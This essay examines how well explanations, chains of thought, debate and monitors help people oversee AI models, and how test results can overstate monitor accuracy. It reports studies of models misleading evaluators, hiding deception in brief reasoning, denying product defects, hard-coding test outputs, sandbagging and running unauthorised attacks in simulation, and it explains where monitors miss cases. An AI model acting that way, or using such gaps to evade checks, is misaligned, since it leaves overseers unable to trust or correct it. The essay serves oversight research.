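An overseer depends more on whatever explanations are left when a model has to write less. Whether those explanations help depends partly on the overseer. In experiments, explanations helped people catch wrong answers when they made the answers quick to check. When people had no good way to check, explanations mostly made them more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong. Overseers can learn more about how their tools perform on hard tasks, but every method relies at some point on answers that somebody can verify.

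### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measured it with mazes of three sizes. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze and was wrong a fifth of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path to the exit highlighted, and this path ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

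The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no notable difference in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people were weighing up effort. Checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze, but it saves almost no work on a small one. In follow-up experiments, over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more.

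Explanations helped most on the hardest tasks, which is evidence against the pessimistic claim. But although the mazes were hard to solve, anyone could check a path once it was on the screen, and the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may have no flaw the reader can see.

Training can make the flaws harder to spot, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. After this training, evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The models had become hardly any more accurate, but people approved many more of their wrong answers:

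| Task | Basis of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Human judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | General chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and they contradicted themselves less. The programmers could run the code and write their own tests, but wrong programs often passed those tests too.

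When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, but the problem isn't specific to small models. If overseers can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training on their approval rewards both.

Later studies mostly reach similar conclusions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was correct. The participants couldn't check the answers, which is close to the situation that worries overseers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways to help people judge answers on topics where they were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. These methods gave no overall advantage over letting people consult the model.

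Reading explanations more closely may not solve the problem. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. An undisclosed influence is also an omission, so readers would probably struggle to notice that too. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning repetitive and hard to follow, and fell back on web searches and their own knowledge. Hard tasks tend to produce longer reasoning, and they leave readers fewer of these outside checks.

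Asking people which explanation format they like isn't a good way to choose one. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study with 50 participants, found that a simpler chain of thought was better for finding errors than the format people preferred.

### Can models do the checking?

In a *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a judge, who can be a human or another model, questions it. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several experiments in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with these consultancies than with debates. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opposing model has a reason to point that evidence out.

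Debate doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best for any given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the overseen system got stronger.

Those experiments had known answers, but in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, a task with no answer key. Experienced researchers scored proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments of which proposal is better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5,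 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60% is close to what guessing could produce. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals respond to the same question, as in those 18, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. The models had no explanation tools, but the pairs were also unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

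### Four combinations of difficulty

A task can be easy or hard for the model and easy or hard for the overseer, which gives four situations. Here, a task is easy for the model if the model can reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, which is not quite the same as having a low error rate.

| | Easy for the model | Hard for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for the overseer | Multiplying four-digit numbers, if the overseer has a calculator | A sudoku |
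| Hard for the overseer | A graduate science question, if the overseer is not a specialist | A long and original piece of research |

In the top row, the overseer can check the answer and hardly needs an explanation. For the piece of research, the overseer at least has text that the answer depended on, even if it leaves out some influences or is too advanced to follow. For the science question, the overseer may have no way to check the answer and no reasoning to read. GPT-6 Astra answered most such questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, but a non-specialist would have had little chance of spotting the wrong answers.

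Which of the four situations is worst depends on what the overseer is worried about. Honest mistakes are probably more common when the task is hard for both the model and the overseer. Concealment is easier when the task is well within the model's ability, because the model can pick a biased or deliberately wrong answer without leaving a trace in the text. The science question is therefore the worst case for an overseer worried about deception.

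It is also becoming more common as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, though overseers can counter this by bringing in specialists or building better ways to check answers.

### Do harmful acts require difficult reasoning?

The worst case would matter less if dangerous acts were always hard for the model, because it would then have to plan them in writing. This is plausible for some of the most feared acts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tests in which Astra carried out a range of unauthorised attack activities, and such attacks generally take many steps. Long acts also leave a record of commands and files that a monitor can inspect, even if the model writes little reasoning.

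But harmful acts can also be very simple. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a customer-support model denied a known product defect in 55.6% of the conversations where there was one. Its reasoning averaged only about 124 tokens, and a monitor reading it caught 39.5% of the denials. Another model cheated on coding tasks by writing programs that hard-coded the outputs the tests expected. Its reasoning averaged about 53 tokens and often described a general solution that the model didn't use. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating.

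Researchers deliberately trained both models in ways that led them to hide their behaviour, so these figures don't show how often ordinary models do this, but they do show that deception can take very little reasoning. The harm depends more on the circumstances than on the difficulty of the act. For example, denying a defect in a child's car seat is no harder than denying one in a phone case, but it could do much more harm.

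A difficult plan can also include easy decisions. For example, a model reviewing another model's code can approve a dangerous change with a single word. It may need to reason to find the flaw, but it can then approve the change anyway without writing out any more reasoning. An argument that dangerous acts are hard therefore has to cover each decision that could cause harm, as well as the whole plan.

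### How a test can overstate a tool's accuracy

Suppose a tool catches 90% of bad cases on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones. If a share $h$ of the bad cases are hard, its overall recall is

$$\text{recall} = 0.9(1-h) + 0.6h$$

On a test set that is 90% easy, the tool catches 87% of bad cases. If 80% of the bad cases in real use are hard, the same tool catches only 66% of them.

An overseer who knew recall on easy and hard cases and the real value of $h$ could correct for this. But a mostly easy test set gives a poor estimate of recall on hard cases. If the test had 200 bad cases, only 20 would be hard. Catching 12 of those would give an estimated recall of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Real-world recall could then be anywhere from 47% to 83%, even if the easy-case figure is exactly right. Testing 200 hard cases would narrow the interval for hard cases to about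 53% to 67%.

The share of bad cases that are hard, $h$, is difficult to estimate because overseers mostly see the cases they catch. Suppose 80% of bad cases are hard, and the tool catches 10% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones. It then catches 26% of all bad cases, and 31% of those it catches are hard. An overseer who assumed that 31% of all bad cases were hard would estimate the tool's overall recall at 65%. The overseer could correct this by dividing the number of caught cases at each difficulty level by the recall at that level, but only if the recall on hard cases is known and above zero.

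Difficulty is only one way test cases can differ from real ones. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

### Testing on harder cases

The most direct remedy is to report results separately for each level of difficulty, as Xiong and colleagues did with logic puzzles of three sizes. An overseer can then weight the results to match the difficulty of the tasks a model will do. Each level needs enough correctly labeled bad cases for a reliable estimate, so the hardest level can only include cases that testers are able to label correctly.

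Overseers could also rate difficulty on two scales, one for whether the model can answer without writing out its reasoning and one for how often overseers misjudge the answer. Sorting only by the model's error rate would class the graduate science questions that Astra answers without written reasoning as easy, although they are hard for a non-specialist.

Researchers can get labels on harder tasks by planting the property they want to detect. Even when they don't know the answer to a question, they know whether they added a hint to the prompt or trained the model to underperform. In an auditing game, one team plants a property in a model and another tries to find it. AISI published an auditing game in December 2025 that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

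A tool that finds planted problems may miss natural ones. In earlier work, researchers trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared, and a probe detected those programs with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to deceive.

Their model may not have known that its programs were wrong, in which case the probe had no deception to detect. An overseer would still want to catch those programs. Another reason for caution is that Karvonen and colleagues found that internal tools helped with trained-in quirks but not with natural behaviour.

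Overseers can also measure how a tool's accuracy changes with difficulty and extend the trend to tasks that nobody can check. If the tool catches 90%, 85% and 80% of bad cases at three levels of increasing difficulty, a straight line predicts 75% at the next. They can test this method by using only the easier levels to predict the tool's accuracy at the hardest level they can check, then comparing the predicted accuracy with the measured one.

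A successful prediction is only weak evidence about much higher difficulty levels. The probe experiments gave conflicting results even for fairly small increases in difficulty, since probes transferred well to questions that needed rarer facts but badly to questions with more steps. The trend could also break suddenly. A CoT monitor might do well as long as the model has to write out its reasoning, then fail on a harder-looking task that the model has learned to do without writing it out.

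*Weak-to-strong supervision* applies a similar idea to training. A weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains why this might become necessary with the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Researchers can measure how well the method works because they know the right answers and withhold them from the weaker model. On code that nobody understands, people might make systematic mistakes that the weaker model never made.

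### Abstaining and combining tools

A tool could give no explanation for inputs it handles badly. Attribution graphs already come with scores for how much of the computation they cover, and monitors can report their confidence. TASTE shows that being selective can raise agreement but leave fewer cases. Keeping only judgments researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Requiring a clear difference in scores helped raise it to 77%, but left just 92 pairs.

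Abstaining makes the remaining explanations more reliable but leaves the excluded cases unexplained. Overseers then need another way to handle those cases, such as asking a specialist or refusing to let the model act. If most of the important tasks are hard, this could take up much of the specialists' time or block much of the model's useful work. Abstaining also depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy, which it sometimes isn't. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, evaluators were more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right when it came from a model trained with RLHF.

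Combining tools can reduce the number of missed cases, as long as the tools don't all miss the same ones. Suppose two tools each catch 90% of easy bad cases and 60% of hard ones, and at each level of difficulty their misses are unrelated. If the overseer investigates whenever either tool raises an alarm, these are the shares of bad cases missed:

| | Test set, 10% hard | Real use, 80% hard |
|---|---|---|
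| One tool | 13% | 34% |
| Two tools | 2.5% | 13% |

Adding the second tool greatly reduces misses in real use. But the miss rate in real use is now about five times the rate in the test, up from less than three times with one tool, so a combination can do very well on an easy test and still miss many hard cases. The second tool also adds false alarms, and it doesn't help at all if it misses exactly the same cases as the first.

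Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will both miss an influence that the text leaves out. A probe might catch it, because it doesn't depend on the model writing anything. Checking one model with a different one can help too. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's response to another's answer to predict whether the answer was wrong. On MMLU, models of the same size from different families worked best, and a larger gap in ability brought no benefit. On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, stronger checkers did better. Results on GSM8K showed no clear trend.

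OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents in layers, starting with activation probes, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ending with a human response. Layering saves money if the cheap layers filter what the expensive ones examine. But if each layer receives only what the previous one flagged, a case that the probes miss never reaches a person. Sending a random sample of unflagged cases to the later layers would help measure how often the probes miss something.

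### Training for informative reasoning

The remedies so far take the model as it is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead changes what the model writes, by rewarding reasoning that helps predict its output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. A chain $z$ that led to output $o$ earns the reward

$$r = \frac{1}{|o|}\left[\ln p(o \mid x, z) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

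where $|o|$ is the length of the output in tokens and the sum covers all the chains, including $z$. Suppose there are four chains and the output is one token. If the model gives that output a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If the probability is 0.8 after every chain, the reasoning adds nothing that would help a reader predict this output, and the reward is zero.

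The method focuses on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain, so the model can't easily gain reward by giving ordinary sentences a private meaning.

It worked well on the model that denied product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%. It worked less well on the model that cheated on coding tasks. Cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, but the monitor caught only 37.4% of what was left. Rewarding longer reasoning helped monitors much less in both cases.

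The gains may be smaller on harder tasks. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its legibility and completeness, then used the new method to restore them. The method recovered 56.3% of the loss on GPQA, 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on the AIME mathematics competition. But the training questions came from GPQA, so these differences could reflect familiarity with the subject. The losses were also small, at most about 0.3 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

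Anwar, Bakker and colleagues point out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) that more informative reasoning helps only if the monitor understands it.

The reward also measures only how much the reasoning helps predict the output beyond what the prompt already provides. If every chain uses the patient's sex in the same way without mentioning it, mentioning it may not make the output easier to predict. The reward would then not train the model to disclose the influence.

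Other training can undo the benefits, as happened when Google accidentally penalized written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run whose grader couldn't see the reasoning. This suggests that developers should hide the reasoning from graders.

Yet *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that grading only a model's outputs can also distort its reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes two training changes that reduce these effects.

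### Tasks beyond human ability

None of these remedies can establish the truth about a task that nobody can check. Planting a property gives certain knowledge of that property only, and extending a trend assumes that the trend continues. Several tools that agree may share an error. A model can write reasoning that predicts its answer perfectly even if the answer is wrong.

Human agreement is a poor substitute for an answer key once models become better judges than people. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a benchmark like TASTE are wrong. A perfect judge of research proposals would score 90%, and so would a judge that repeated all the human mistakes but got a different tenth of the pairs wrong. Researchers couldn't tell the two apart by their scores, and might train the perfect judge to make human errors.

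Some hard tasks can be made checkable. A highlighted path made the large mazes checkable, and computer-verifiable proofs do the same for some mathematics. People can also wait for results, for instance by running an experiment that a model proposed. Overseers who can choose tasks could favour those that allow such checks. But a verified proof doesn't show why the model chose that theorem, and waiting for results doesn't help if the harm is irreversible.

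### What imperfect tools add

A tool that gets worse with difficulty can still be most valuable on hard tasks, because checking the output gets worse too. Suppose an overseer who checks only outputs catches 95% of bad cases on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. The overseer then adds a tool that catches 90% of the remaining bad cases on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
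|---|---|---|
| Caught by checking outputs | 95% | 20% |
| Caught with the tool as well | 99.5% | 68% |
| Improvement, in percentage points | 4.5 | 48 |

These numbers are invented, and a real tool might miss the same cases as the output check. But there is direct evidence that reading a model's written reasoning helps. Guan and colleagues found that, in practical settings, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Korbak and colleagues recommend adding such monitoring to existing safety methods, and note that every known method of overseeing AI misses some misbehaviour.

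The benefit of these tools depends on how overseers use the results. Suppose 10% of a model's actions on some hard task are harmful, and a tool catches 60% of these while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. If the tool flags an action, the chance that it is harmful rises from 10% to 57%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 4.5%. Overseers therefore have good reason to stop and investigate when an action is flagged, but little reason to relax other safeguards when it isn't. The studies of over-reliance suggest that people struggle to keep this distinction in mind once they have read a convincing explanation. One response is to use the tools to choose which actions to investigate, and to have people judge the answer before they see the model's argument for it.
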